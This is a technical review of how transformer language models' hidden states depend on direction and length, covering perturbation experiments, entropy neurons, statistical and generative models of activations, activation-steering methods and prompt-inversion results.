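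The same effect occurs when researchers steer a model by adding a vector to its hidden states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports states with an average length of about 1,640 and a root mean square of about 36, so normalisation divides the added vector's effect on the token scores by about 36. An added vector of length 500 was 31% as long as the average state. One of length 1,500 raised the average cosine between the states and the intended direction to 0.74.

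### Changing angle and length by equal amounts

A 5% change in length and a 5° turn move a vector by different distances, so comparing their effects directly would be unfair. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, made the distances equal. For a state of length r and a chosen distance δ, they either changed the length to r + δ or r − δ, picking the sign at random, or turned the state in a random direction by the angle

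$$\theta=2\arcsin\left(\frac{\delta}{2r}\right)$$

With r = 20 and δ = 5, the state becomes 25% longer or shorter, or turns by 14°.

They made these changes in Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model with LayerNorm whose hidden states have 1,024 coordinates, at every token position in each of layers 8 to 15. Hidden states in those layers usually had lengths of 15 to 25. They measured loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences and accuracy on 200 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". The model got a pair right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Without the changes, the loss was 4.11 and the accuracy was 89.5%.

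| Distance δ | Added loss, length changed | Added loss, angle changed | Accuracy, length changed | Accuracy, angle changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | – | – |

At the smallest distance, turning the state raised the loss 43 times as much as changing its length did, but at the largest distance it raised the loss only 1.4 times as much. The ratio falls partly because the damage from turning levels off. From δ = 10 upwards, the loss with turned states exceeds 10.8, the loss from guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens. The largest length changes also affect direction, because subtracting 20 from the length of a vector of length 15 leaves it pointing the opposite way.

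The small changes are the most informative, and their results are consistent with the argument from normalisation. Eight independent displacements of length 5 would add up to roughly 14 without any amplification. After layer 15, the states with changed lengths were 12.7 from the originals, and the turned states were 35.9 from them. The model therefore amplified the changes in direction but hardly amplified the changes in length.

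### Does length matter more for grammar?

Changing the lengths lowered accuracy on the sentence pairs more than turning the states did, the opposite of the pattern for perplexity. At δ = 5, changing the lengths lowered accuracy by 20.4 percentage points. Turning the states lowered it by only 1.6 points, even though it raised perplexity on the Wikipedia sentences from 61 to about 2,600. Neuropsychologists call such a crossover a double dissociation and treat it as evidence that two abilities depend on partly separate mechanisms. Vardhan and Teja therefore propose that direction mainly guides attention, while length helps with syntax.

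The experiment doesn't establish this, because the two tests differ in both task and scoring. Loss depends on the probability of every token in a passage, while accuracy depends only on which of two similar sentences is more probable. A disturbance that lowers the probability of both sentences by the same factor raises the loss without changing the accuracy.

The random signs may also have affected accuracy. Random turns in a thousand dimensions probably all do about the same amount of damage, so their effects on the two sentences would largely cancel. But lengthening and shortening can do different amounts of damage. If the states in one sentence become longer and those in the other shorter, the model may rank the wrong sentence higher for reasons unrelated to grammar. Using the same signs for both sentences would test this.

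Vardhan and Teja also report that tokens deeper in a sentence's grammatical tree have slightly longer hidden states, with a correlation of 0.14. Changing the states' lengths reduced this correlation by 75%, while changing their directions reduced it by 11%. But randomly changing any quantity weakens its correlation with everything else, so this result would appear whether or not the model used length to track grammar. Even before these changes, depth accounted for only 2% of the variation in length.

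The length holds little grammatical information. In another test, simple classifiers trained to identify a token's part of speech from its hidden state were 82.3% accurate with the full vector, 81.6% with the direction alone and 29.7% with the length alone. Guessing would be 16.7% accurate.

To find out how the damage spreads, Vardhan and Teja repeated the δ = 5 experiment while restoring some of the model's internal values to what they would have been without the changes. Restoring the outputs of the attention blocks undid 28.4% of the loss added by turning and 15.2% of the loss added by length changes. Restoring the LayerNorm outputs in layers 8 to 15 undid 13.7% and 29.9%, respectively. They conclude that the damage follows two partly separate pathways.

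However, these repairs overlap. If every block in layers 8 to 15 receives its original normalised input, the attention blocks also produce their original outputs. LayerNorm repair therefore includes attention repair in those layers and also repairs the feed-forward blocks. For turned states, LayerNorm repair undid less of the damage than attention repair alone. One explanation is that the feed-forward blocks partly correct the turn when they receive the disturbed state, and restoring their inputs prevents this. Such a correction would not be evidence that direction and length have separate pathways.

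### Does the type of normalisation change the answer?

Results from other models only partly agree. The numbers below are for δ = 2, except for the recovery figures.

| Model | Normalisation | Added loss from turning, relative to length changes | Recovery by attention repair, turning | Recovery by attention repair, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | LayerNorm | 23.2 | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | LayerNorm | 56.8 | 23.8% | 2.0% |
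| OPT-1.3B | LayerNorm | 32.7 | 27.0% | 34.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | RMSNorm | 0.2 | – | – |

Changing the direction of hidden states did far more damage than changing their length in all three models with LayerNorm, but the pattern of recovery that suggested separate pathways was reversed in OPT. The higher ratio in Pythia-1.4B may reflect longer hidden states rather than a greater role for direction in larger models. If its hidden states are longer than those of Pythia-410M, a distance of 2 is a smaller relative change, and smaller changes give higher ratios.

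TinyLlama is the real exception, with length changes doing about five times as much damage as direction changes. Vardhan and Teja suggest that RMSNorm is the likely reason. It isn't clear from the formulas why it would be, since both kinds of normalisation remove the length of their input. TinyLlama also differs from the other models in its training data and feed-forward blocks. Very short hidden states could explain part of the result, because a distance of 2 would then be a large relative change. But in Pythia, the ratio of direction damage to length damage only fell to 1.4 even when the changes were about as large as the state itself, so short states alone probably wouldn't lower it to TinyLlama's 0.2. A much better test would be to train two models that differ only in normalisation and match distances relative to the states' lengths.

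### Scrambling the remainder or halving it

Guda also compared changes in direction with changes in length, but did not match their sizes. Guda split each hidden state into four parts at right angles to one another: the component along the predicted token's readout direction, about four leading principal components of what was left, about ten further components, and the remainder, which spans thousands of directions.

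Guda changed one part at a time, at a layer about an eighth of the way through each of ten instruction-tuned models. Guda measured the effect on the next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. Guda either scrambled the remainder by randomly shuffling its coordinates and flipping their signs, which keeps its length but destroys its direction, or halved it, which keeps its direction. The average divergence was 2.846 nats for scrambling and 0.047 nats for halving, a ratio of about 60.

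Halving a remainder of length f moves it by f/2. Scrambling its direction leaves it roughly perpendicular to where it was, so it moves about √2·f, or 2.8 times as far. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so scrambling would produce about 8 times the divergence even if direction had no special importance.

The same calculation is possible for the two smaller parts, which Guda rotated at random or halved. The rotations turned them by 102° and 80° on average.

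| Part of the hidden state | Direction randomised | Length halved | Ratio | Ratio expected from distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About four leading components | 0.052 | 0.010 | 5.2 | 9.6 |
| About ten further components | 0.038 | 0.005 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| Remainder | 2.846 | 0.047 | 61 | 8 |

In the two smaller parts, distance alone can explain why rotation had a larger effect. The difference in the remainder is much bigger than expected, but the square rule is unreliable at a divergence as large as 2.8 nats. When δ increased from 2 to 5 in Pythia-410M, damage grew roughly as distance to the power 1.5 for rotation and 3.1 for changes in length. At those rates, moving 2.8 times as far would do between 5 and 24 times as much damage. The excess suggests that direction matters more in the remainder, but we can't tell by how much.

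Along with small variations, the remainder also contains most of the vector that all the prompts share, because Guda subtracted the mean when choosing the principal components but not when splitting the states. For example, if the remainder holds 95% of a state's squared length, halving the remainder mostly shortens the state and turns it by only 12°, while scrambling the remainder turns the state by 87°. Scrambling can also move very large values into coordinates where the model never normally has them.

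A fairer test would compare halving the remainder's length with turning it by 29°, because both move it the same distance. Replacing one prompt's deviation from the shared mean with another prompt's could test the variations separately from that mean.

Scrambling also changed generated text more often than halving did. Guda altered the state once, before the first new token, and the models then generated 64 tokens for each of 84 varied prompts. When the change was made early in the network, 6% of the outputs were identical to the originals after scrambling, compared with 39% after halving. Scrambling left fewer outputs unchanged in all ten models, and again when Guda made the change about 70% of the way through the network. Most outputs after early scrambling continued the prompt sensibly in a different way, and only 2.5% were incoherent.

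All ten models use RMSNorm, so TinyLlama's reversal isn't typical of RMSNorm models, at least for changes of this size.

### How added length can lower confidence

Some neurons affect predictions mainly by making the hidden state longer. A neuron is one coordinate of a feed-forward block's inner layer, and it adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the hidden state. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) searched the last feed-forward block for neurons whose vectors are long but hardly change the token scores directly.

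Entropy neurons write almost entirely to directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768, and they have little effect on any token's score. Writing to them still lengthens the hidden state, so the final normalisation divides the whole state by a larger number. This brings the token scores closer together and makes the model less confident.

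A three-coordinate example shows the mechanism. Suppose the final state is (4, 3, 0), and two tokens have the readout directions (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0), so the unembedding ignores the third coordinate. An entropy neuron adds 12 to that coordinate. With RMSNorm and no gain, the results are:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| State | (4, 3, 0) | (4, 3, 12) |
| Length | 5 | 13 |
| Normalised state | (1.39, 1.04, 0) | (0.53, 0.40, 1.60) |
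| Token scores | 6.93 and 5.20 | 2.66 and 2.00 |
| Token probabilities | 0.85 and 0.15 | 0.66 and 0.34 |

The first token still wins, but by much less. Without the final normalisation, the added 12 would have had no effect at all.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed neurons at their average values over 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the final LayerNorm working normally and once with its divisor held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, holding the divisor constant did not significantly change the effect on the loss. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and for some of them nearly all of it. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, so the mechanism works with RMSNorm as well.

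One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Its effect is strongest when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model the same 100 tokens twice in a row, which made the second half easy to predict. Keeping the neuron's activation from rising above its first-half average made the model far more confident in the second half, reducing the entropy of its predictions there by up to 70%.

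This is good evidence that models use length to control confidence, but the added length has to lie in particular directions. Doubling the state (4, 3, 0) would leave both probabilities unchanged. Adding 12 to the third coordinate lengthens the state but also turns it by 67°, away from the directions that the unembedding uses. Turning the state by the same angle without changing its length would lower the confidence just as much. After the last block, confidence therefore depends on the share of the state's length that lies along the directions the unembedding uses.

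### Is the readout direction unusually far from the main variation?

The readout direction of the predicted token determines its score, yet the hidden states vary little along it. Averaged over the layers of ten models, the angle between this direction and the principal components was 83.8° for constrained prompts, 86.7° for story openings and 85.8° for the varied prompts. Guda interprets these angles near 90° as a sign that most of the variation lies away from the readout direction, which protects the prediction from noise.

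But random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly at right angles. The squared cosine between a random direction and a set of k principal components averages k/d, which gives the following typical angles:

| Number of components | d = 2,880 | d = 4,096 | d = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9° | 89.1° | 89.4° |
| 4 | 87.9° | 88.2° | 88.7° |
| 12 | 86.3° | 86.9° | 87.8° |

The readout direction is therefore at least as close to the principal components as a random direction would be, and often closer. An average angle of 86.7° is about what chance would produce with 12 components, while 83.8° is smaller than chance would produce with any number of components in the table. Guda doesn't say how many components each angle involves, so we can't say exactly how much closer the readout direction is. In the final layer, the angle for constrained prompts falls to about 73°, which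 is much smaller than chance would produce.

These angles don't show that training turns variation away from the readout. A better baseline would be the readout directions of other tokens, which aren't random because they share a common component. Guda acknowledges that the study doesn't establish whether a random direction, or the second most likely token's direction, would reveal the same organisation. Oskin found that small rotations towards the readout do far more damage than random ones, which is stronger evidence that models keep variation separate from the readout.

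The angles show that a direction can be important without having much variance. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that later layers use low-variance directions in the residual stream.

### Low variance in one sample, high variance in another

Directions outside the leading components can also be essential for generating text. In another experiment, Guda rotated selected groups of directions about 70% of the way through the network at every generation step. One group consisted of the directions along which the remainder changed most from one generated token to the next.

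| Directions rotated | Number | Outputs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading components across prompts | 12 | 6.1% |
| Next components across prompts | 16 | 4.0% |
| Largest components of the remainder across prompts | 33 to 51 | 9.0% |
| Largest components of the remainder across generated tokens | 64 (10 in one model) | 92.3% |
| Random directions | 12 | 2.1% |

A failed output was repetitive, fragmentary or otherwise incoherent. The number of directions probably doesn't explain the 92.3%, because rotating up to 51 other directions in the remainder rarely caused failure. But Guda didn't match how far the rotations moved the states, and the directions that change most between tokens may also hold more of the state's length.

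Hidden states vary little along these directions between prompts at the last token, but they vary a lot across successive tokens, which is how Guda found the directions. The experiment therefore shows that a ranking by variance depends on the sample, and that directions near the bottom of one ranking can be near the top of another.

Replacing the remainder with its value from the previous step also changed the output within the first two generated tokens, for every prompt in all ten models. This is not very surprising, because the remainder is probably most of the hidden state, so the replacement mostly gave the model the previous step's state.

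The leading components across prompts mattered, even though rotating them seldom caused failure. The text changed at the first generated token in 64% of cases, compared with 28% for the next components, and often became a different kind of response, such as advice on how to write the story. But rotating the leading components only once, early in the network, had little effect on the next-token probabilities. In the seven models without mixture-of-experts layers, the part of the state that Guda had turned by about 102° was back within 2° of its original direction by the second-to-last layer. When a single change has little effect, the model may still use the directions involved, because later layers may have undone the change.

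## How should a model of hidden states use these regularities?

A statistical model of hidden states should reproduce their mean, covariance and lengths. States that match all three can still be easy to tell from real ones, because a language model responds to them differently. A Gaussian is a good baseline, but editing hidden states while a language model generates text requires a statistical model closer to their true distribution.

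### Five models of increasing detail

| Model | Norm spread | Covariance spectrum | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with the measured mean and covariance | follows from the mean and covariance, and can be wrong | correct | clusters, and any dependence between coordinates beyond correlation |
| Simple distribution on a sphere | zero | nearly flat | every difference between directions except the mean |
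| Leading k principal components | can change | correct up to component k, then zero | directions with little variance |
| Sparse dictionary | can be correct | can be correct | which features occur together, unless the model includes this |
| Learned generative model | learned from data | learned from data | whatever training failed to capture |

A Gaussian's mean and covariance determine its norm spread, so we can't set the spread separately. If it doesn't match the measured spread, we can rescale each sample to a length drawn from the measured lengths. Rescaling hardly changes the covariance spectrum when the Gaussian's lengths vary by only a few percent, but it can change the spectrum a lot when they vary by 30%.

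The standard distribution on a sphere is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, whose density at a unit vector **x** is proportional to exp(κ**μ** · **x**). The vector **μ** is the mean direction, and κ controls how tightly the points cluster around it. All directions at right angles to **μ** have the same variance, so the participation ratio (PR) is close to d. The distribution therefore reproduces the thin shell of hidden states but not their spectrum.

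Truncation by principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the leading k components and discards the rest. No other k-dimensional projection has a smaller average squared error, but the discarded part can still matter to the model, as Wang and colleagues found for the residual stream. Truncation also shortens the states. If the mean is zero and truncation removes half of the squared length, the leading components are 41% larger after RMSNorm than they would be without truncation, and the next block receives them at that size.

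### A hundred thousand features and a PR of 4

A sparse dictionary, such as one learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), can contain many more features than a hidden state has coordinates, which researchers call superposition. At most 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular in a space of 4,096 dimensions, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.016. If 100 features of strength 1 are active and we read one of them with a dot product, the others add noise of about 0.16, which is usually small enough for us to tell whether that feature is active.

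Rare features hardly affect the participation ratio because they add little variance. A feature that is active with probability p, always at strength a, has a variance of a²p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 when a = 1 and p = 0.001.

Suppose 100,000 such rare features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and one common feature, which might distinguish prose from computer code, always has the value +10 or −10 with equal probability. The common feature has a variance of 100. The rare features together also have a variance of about 100, spread over all 4,096 dimensions.

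| Features | PR |
|---|---|
| The 100,000 rare features alone | about 3,900 |
| The rare features and the common one | 3.99 |
| The same, plus 1,000 more rare features | 4.03 |

A participation ratio of 4 is therefore compatible with a hundred thousand features. Keeping the top four principal components would preserve the common feature but only about 0.1% of the variance from the other features.

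These states also lie in a thin shell. The common feature always adds 100 to the squared length. Roughly 100 rare features are active at a time, so together they add about 100, give or take 10. Including the small overlaps between features, the norm spread is about 0.027. A Gaussian with the same mean and covariance has a norm spread of about 0.3, so a Gaussian model can greatly overestimate the variation in length when features are sparse. The example has nearly the same PR and norm spread as Guda's constrained prompts, without a large shared mean. A shared mean is still the more likely explanation for those prompts, since they were so similar.

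A model that chooses features independently is probably too simple for real states. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) compares three ways of building artificial states from the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The first chooses features at random, the second also matches how often they are active, and the third also imitates the angles between them. The average cosine between two real states was 0.42 after subtracting the SAE's learned offset. Independent features with nearly orthogonal directions would usually give a value close to zero.

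### Why dictionary training needs length normalisation

An SAE learns its features by minimising squared reconstruction error, which gives long vectors more weight than short ones. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations make the first token's state so long that the same percentage error adds roughly 26,000 times as much to the loss as it would at an ordinary token. Much of the training could go toward reconstructing that one vector.

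Developers can divide every vector by the same constant, for example to give the set an average length of √d. This makes training settings easier to reuse between layers, but the first token still dominates. Dividing each vector by its own length gives all tokens equal weight, but the software must store the lengths to restore the original states. Developers can also leave out the first token. The remaining states may then not need individual normalisation, because with a norm spread of 3%, their squared lengths vary by only about 6%.

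### Learning the whole distribution

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained networks called Generative Latent Priors (GLPs) to generate hidden states without assuming that the states are Gaussian or sparse. The training data were a billion hidden states from the middle layer of Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, collected as the models processed web pages from the FineWeb dataset. They used every token position except the marker at the beginning of each text. They standardised each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1, which stops a few large coordinates from dominating the error.

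The GLP learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. For a standardised state **z**₀ and Gaussian noise **ε** of the same size, training works as follows:

1. Pick a number t between 0 and 1 at random.
2. Mix the state with noise to get **z**_t = (1 − t)**z**₀ + t**ε**.
3. Give the network **z**_t and t, and train it to predict the velocity **ε** − **z**₀, the direction from the state to the noise.

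To generate a new state, the software starts from pure noise at t = 1 and takes many small steps against the predicted velocity until t = 0. The network is a stack of feed-forward blocks. It has no attention because it models one token at a time.

To check the samples, Luo and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance between 50,000 generated states and 50,000 real ones. For means **m**₁ and **m**₂ and covariances C₁ and C₂, it is

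$$\lVert\mathbf{m}_1-\mathbf{m}_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\left(C_1+C_2-2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

| States compared with real ones | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real states | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| States generated by the largest GLP | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Reconstructions by an SAE | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The GLP's samples were closer to real states in Fréchet distance than the SAE's reconstructions were, even though the SAE started from real states. But Fréchet distance depends only on the mean and covariance, so samples from a fitted Gaussian would score about as well as real states, and better than the GLP. Luo and colleagues also found that generated and real states looked alike when plotted along the top two principal components, but the SAE's reconstructions looked like real states too. Neither check shows that the GLP learned anything a Gaussian would miss. Comparing the norm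 spread of generated and real states would be a simple extra test.

The training loss is better evidence. The best linear denoiser uses only the mean and covariance. If standardised states have variances λ_i along their principal components, its loss, averaged over t and over coordinates, is

$$\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d\sqrt{\lambda_i}$$

This equals 1.57 if all the variances are equal, and about 1.08 if they fall as 1/i with d = 2,048. For GLPs trained on the smaller Llama model, Luo and colleagues fitted the loss as a function of C, the number of arithmetic operations in training:

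$$L(C)=0.52+435.1\,C^{-0.169}$$

The largest GLP, with 3.3 billion parameters, should have a loss of about 0.76 on this curve. That is well below both linear values, which suggests that it learned structure beyond the covariance. But a much steeper spectrum could also lower the linear loss, so we would need the measured spectrum of the standardised states to be sure. The curve also implies that each sixtyfold increase in computation halves the gap between the loss and its floor of 0.52.

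Luo and colleagues also tested whether the language model could still use the GLP's states. They mixed real states half and half with noise, denoised them with the GLP in 20 steps, and put them back into Llama 8B. This raised the language model's loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for SAE reconstructions. The GLP's internal neurons also isolated concepts better than SAE features did. On 113 yes/no classification tasks, the best single GLP neuron had an average AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.76 for the best SAE feature. AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

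### Adding a vector changes two things

Steering means changing a model's hidden states during generation to change its behaviour. In additive steering, researchers usually average the hidden states separately for examples with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and take the difference between the two averages. They then add a multiple of that difference to the hidden states of new text.

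Let **s** be the steering direction with length 1, α the strength, r the length of the state **x**, and c the cosine between **x** and **s**. The new length and the new cosine with **s** are

$$\lVert\mathbf{x}+\alpha\mathbf{s}\rVert=\sqrt{r^2+2\alpha rc+\alpha^2},\qquad c_{\text{new}}=\frac{rc+\alpha}{\sqrt{r^2+2\alpha rc+\alpha^2}}$$

The table shows the effect on states that start at right angles to **s**. The last row uses the length of the first token's state in Llama 2 7B.

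| Length before | Strength α | Length after | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 20.6 | 14° |
| 20 | 10 | 22.4 | 27° |
| 20 | 20 | 28.3 | 45° |
| 40 | 10 | 41.2 | 14° |
| 3,044 | 10 | 3,044.02 | 0.2° |

A thin shell makes additive steering more uniform. If lengths range from 19.4 to 20.6, a strength of 10 turns every state by 26° to 27°. But lengths sometimes vary more. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measured norm spread at the last prompt token across ten collections of text. The spread was fairly small in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, but much larger in most layers of Gemma 2 9B. Guda had found thin shells in other Gemma models using 40 similar prompts, so the range of text may explain part of the difference.

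Strong additive steering often makes text repetitive. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, Llama 8B kept repeating that it had been a very good student. After steering, they mixed the state with noise and used the GLP to denoise it. More noise lets the GLP correct the state more but also erases more of its original content. In tests with SAE features, sentiment and three personality traits, adding the GLP step gave better combinations of steering effect and fluency than steering alone. The benefit was greatest when the steering vector was at least as long as the average state. Language models did much of the scoring. The GLP also treats each token separately, so it can't detect whether a state fits its context.

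### Rotating the state instead

Rotation turns the state towards **s** without changing its length. If **v** is the direction of the part of **x** at right angles to **s**, and γ is the desired cosine with **s**, the new state is

$$\mathbf{y}=r\left(\gamma\,\mathbf{s}+\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,\mathbf{v}\right)$$

*Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) traces this approach to a 2024 method called Householder pseudo-rotation. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates states within a fixed plane, on the grounds that RMSNorm emphasises direction over length. *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) rotates states along the shortest path on the sphere towards a direction associated with truthful answers. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), *Spherical Steering* rotates a state only if it is close enough to the opposite direction, as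 measured by a score based on the von Mises–Fisher distribution.

Addition and rotation to the same angle give the next block identical normalised copies of the state, so any difference in their effects must come from how later outputs combine with the stream. The conference version of *Spherical Steering* argues that addition inevitably changes the states' lengths, and that this could damage open-ended generation. Aparin and Gaintseva compared the two methods at matched angles in seven models, steering at 75% of the depth. At large angles, rotation raised perplexity much more than addition did. At γ = 0.7, making the rotated state 20% longer lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for the steered property changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

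They suggest that a longer state has more capacity for other information. A simpler explanation is that rotation shrinks the state's existing content. Rotating a state from a right angle to γ = 0.7 reduces that content to 71% of its original length, but later blocks still add full-size outputs. Reaching the same angle by addition leaves the existing content intact and makes the state 40% longer. Lengthening the rotated state by 40% would give the same result as addition, which may be why 20%, the largest increase they tried, worked best.

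Preserving length doesn't explain why some methods work better than others. Rescaling states to their original lengths after adding a fixed vector hardly changed the results. Turning every state by a fixed angle also preserves length, yet at high strengths it raised perplexity much more than adding the vector did. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to differences in how far each token turns. Much of the damage may come from the first token. Its state is very long, so adding a fixed vector barely turns it, but a fixed rotation turns it as far as any other state and may disrupt the attention sink. Leaving the first token unrotated would test this.

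Rotation does work better in some settings. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) reports that its rotation method scored higher on a safety measure than a matched additive update. The rotations moved the states for harmful prompts but barely moved those for harmless ones, so choosing which states to steer may matter as much as choosing how to move them.

### Following a curved path

Flow-based steering moves a state in several steps, choosing each direction according to where the state has got to. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trained a network to output a velocity for any state **h**, time t and written description of a concept. Their method, FLAS, then updates the state N times:

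$$\mathbf{h}_{k+1}=\mathbf{h}_k+\frac{T}{N}\,\mathbf{v}\left(\mathbf{h}_k,\frac{kT}{N},\text{concept}\right)$$

The total time T sets the strength. If the velocity is the same at every state and time, the steps add up to ordinary additive steering.

On AxBench, a steering benchmark scored from 0 to 2, FLAS reached 1.015 in Gemma 2 2B for concepts absent from its training data, compared with 0.762 for asking for the concept in the prompt. In Gemma 2 9B, the scores were closer, at 1.113 and 1.091. Jin and colleagues conclude that effective steering needs nonlinear changes that depend on token position. But the curved path accounts for only part of the gain. A single-step version of FLAS scored 0.837 in the smaller model, which already beat prompting, and increasing the number of steps from three to ten barely helped. FLAS is trained to make the steered model more likely to produce example responses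 that show the concept, and nothing in this training requires the steered states to resemble natural ones.

*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models the distribution of states given a written description. To edit a state, it moves the state partway towards noise under a description of the current behaviour, then back under a description of the desired one. *Curveball Steering* (2026) curves the path of an edit differently, using a nonlinear version of PCA.

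### Can any prompt produce a steered state?

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered state almost surely equals no state that an unsteered prompt produces. "Almost surely" means with probability 1, and the probability is over the model's random initial weights. The theorem for steering vectors made from differences of averages assumes that:

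- The nonlinearity in the feed-forward blocks is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. GELU satisfies this, but ReLU doesn't.
- The initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. Training then takes a finite number of gradient steps, which an earlier result by Nikolaou and others covers.
- Each of the two averages uses at least two prompts.
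- The model computes with exact real numbers.

If **r̃** is the steered state at some position of one prompt and **r**′ is the unsteered state at any position of another, then

$$P(\tilde{\mathbf{r}}=\mathbf{r}')=0$$

The proof uses the fact that the squared distance between the two states is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, so it is enough to find one setting of the weights where the states differ, which Mishra and colleagues construct. There are only countably many prompts, so the probability that any of them matches is also zero. Someone could choose a steering vector to make two states match, but a further theorem shows that the states at the next position would almost surely differ.

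The theorem rules out exact matches but not near ones. Adding a random vector of length 0.000000001 would also produce a state that no prompt can reach, but would have no noticeable effect. Counting prompts doesn't rule out near matches either. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^10,214 prompts of 2,000 tokens, while a grid with 100 values for each of 4,096 coordinates has only 10^8,192 cells. Their hidden states could still all fall in a small part of the grid, so only experiments can show how close the matches get.

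Mishra and colleagues ran such experiments on three models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer. At each position they tried every token in the vocabulary and compared the resulting state with the steered one. No token produced a close match, and the nearest was usually the one already in the prompt. They also tried prompts with up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour. With enough examples, the model behaved similarly, but its states were further from the steered ones than with no examples. Steering and prompting can therefore produce similar behaviour through different hidden states. But the search covered only a small number of prompts, and in the token-by-token method they assumed that a matching prompt would have the same length as the original.

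### Equal length doesn't make a state natural

A more useful test of whether a state is natural is how the model responds to it. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared real states from Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with three kinds of artificial ones:

- random directions, with lengths that have the same mean and variance as real lengths
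- shuffled states, which take each coordinate from a different real state
- samples from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real states

Researchers measured how much each state grew by passing it through one or more layers and dividing its final length by its initial length. They also rotated each state through a full circle, keeping its length fixed, to see how growth depends on direction. Real states grew modestly. They lay in a range of directions where growth was low, often at a small peak within that range, and states rotated further away grew much more.

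The random directions fell outside the low-growth range, even though their lengths were realistic. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions is almost at right angles to the mean and to every leading component, so it differs from a real state in nearly everything but length. Shuffled and Gaussian states fell inside the range but usually missed the peak, and in many layers they became shorter. At the best layer in each model, growth alone separated real states from Gaussian ones with an AUC of 0.965 to 0.997. Choosing the best layer inflates these figures, but they still show that matching the mean and covariance isn't enough.

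Finlayson and colleagues also found that the path between two real states usually crossed a region where the layers pushed nearby points apart, while the path between two artificial states did not. Real states therefore seem to occupy many separate regions, or basins, which a single Gaussian can't reproduce. In Llama, the growth of artificial states became more like that of real ones over later layers. This partial correction may be why steered models often write coherent text from states that no prompt produces.

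The basins also suggest how far to steer. To make Llama 3.1 8B switch from English to Chinese, Finlayson and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for each state so that the state landed in the nearby Chinese basin. On web text, the model's most likely next token was clearly not Chinese in 6.6% of cases, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength. Choosing the best strength for every token in hindsight would have given 3.9%.

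## Do these regularities help an attacker recover private text?

Similar lengths and a low participation ratio (PR) seem to give an attacker little help. Published attacks use neither statistic and recover most of a prompt from its hidden states using the model's weights, its vocabulary or examples of its hidden states. Belikov and Fedotov measured Llama 2's hidden states for GELO, a defence that uses a secret matrix to mix the states of many tokens. Knowing the lengths or the PR does little to help an attacker undo the mixing, but an attacker who can guess the text may be able to check the guess against the mixed states.

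### Different prompts give different states

Hidden states often pass through hardware that the user doesn't control. In collaborative inference, each participant runs some of a model's layers and sends the results to the next. In a data centre, anyone who can read a GPU's memory may see the hidden states of many customers. Security researchers often assume such an attacker is "honest but curious", meaning they do the computation correctly but record everything they see. If the model is open, the attacker also knows its weights.

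Hidden states can have a low PR and still determine the full text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different prompts almost surely have different hidden states at their last tokens. The assumptions and method are much the same as in Mishra and colleagues' theorem about steering, so for any two prompts, the proof only has to find one setting of the weights that gives them different states. If the last tokens differ, switching off every block is enough, because the final state is then the token's embedding plus its position vector. If the prompts differ only earlier, one attention head can bring information about the first differing token to the last position.

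This result is compatible with any PR. If a model placed the states of 1,000 prompts at 1,000 different points along a line, their PR would be 1, but each point would still identify its prompt.

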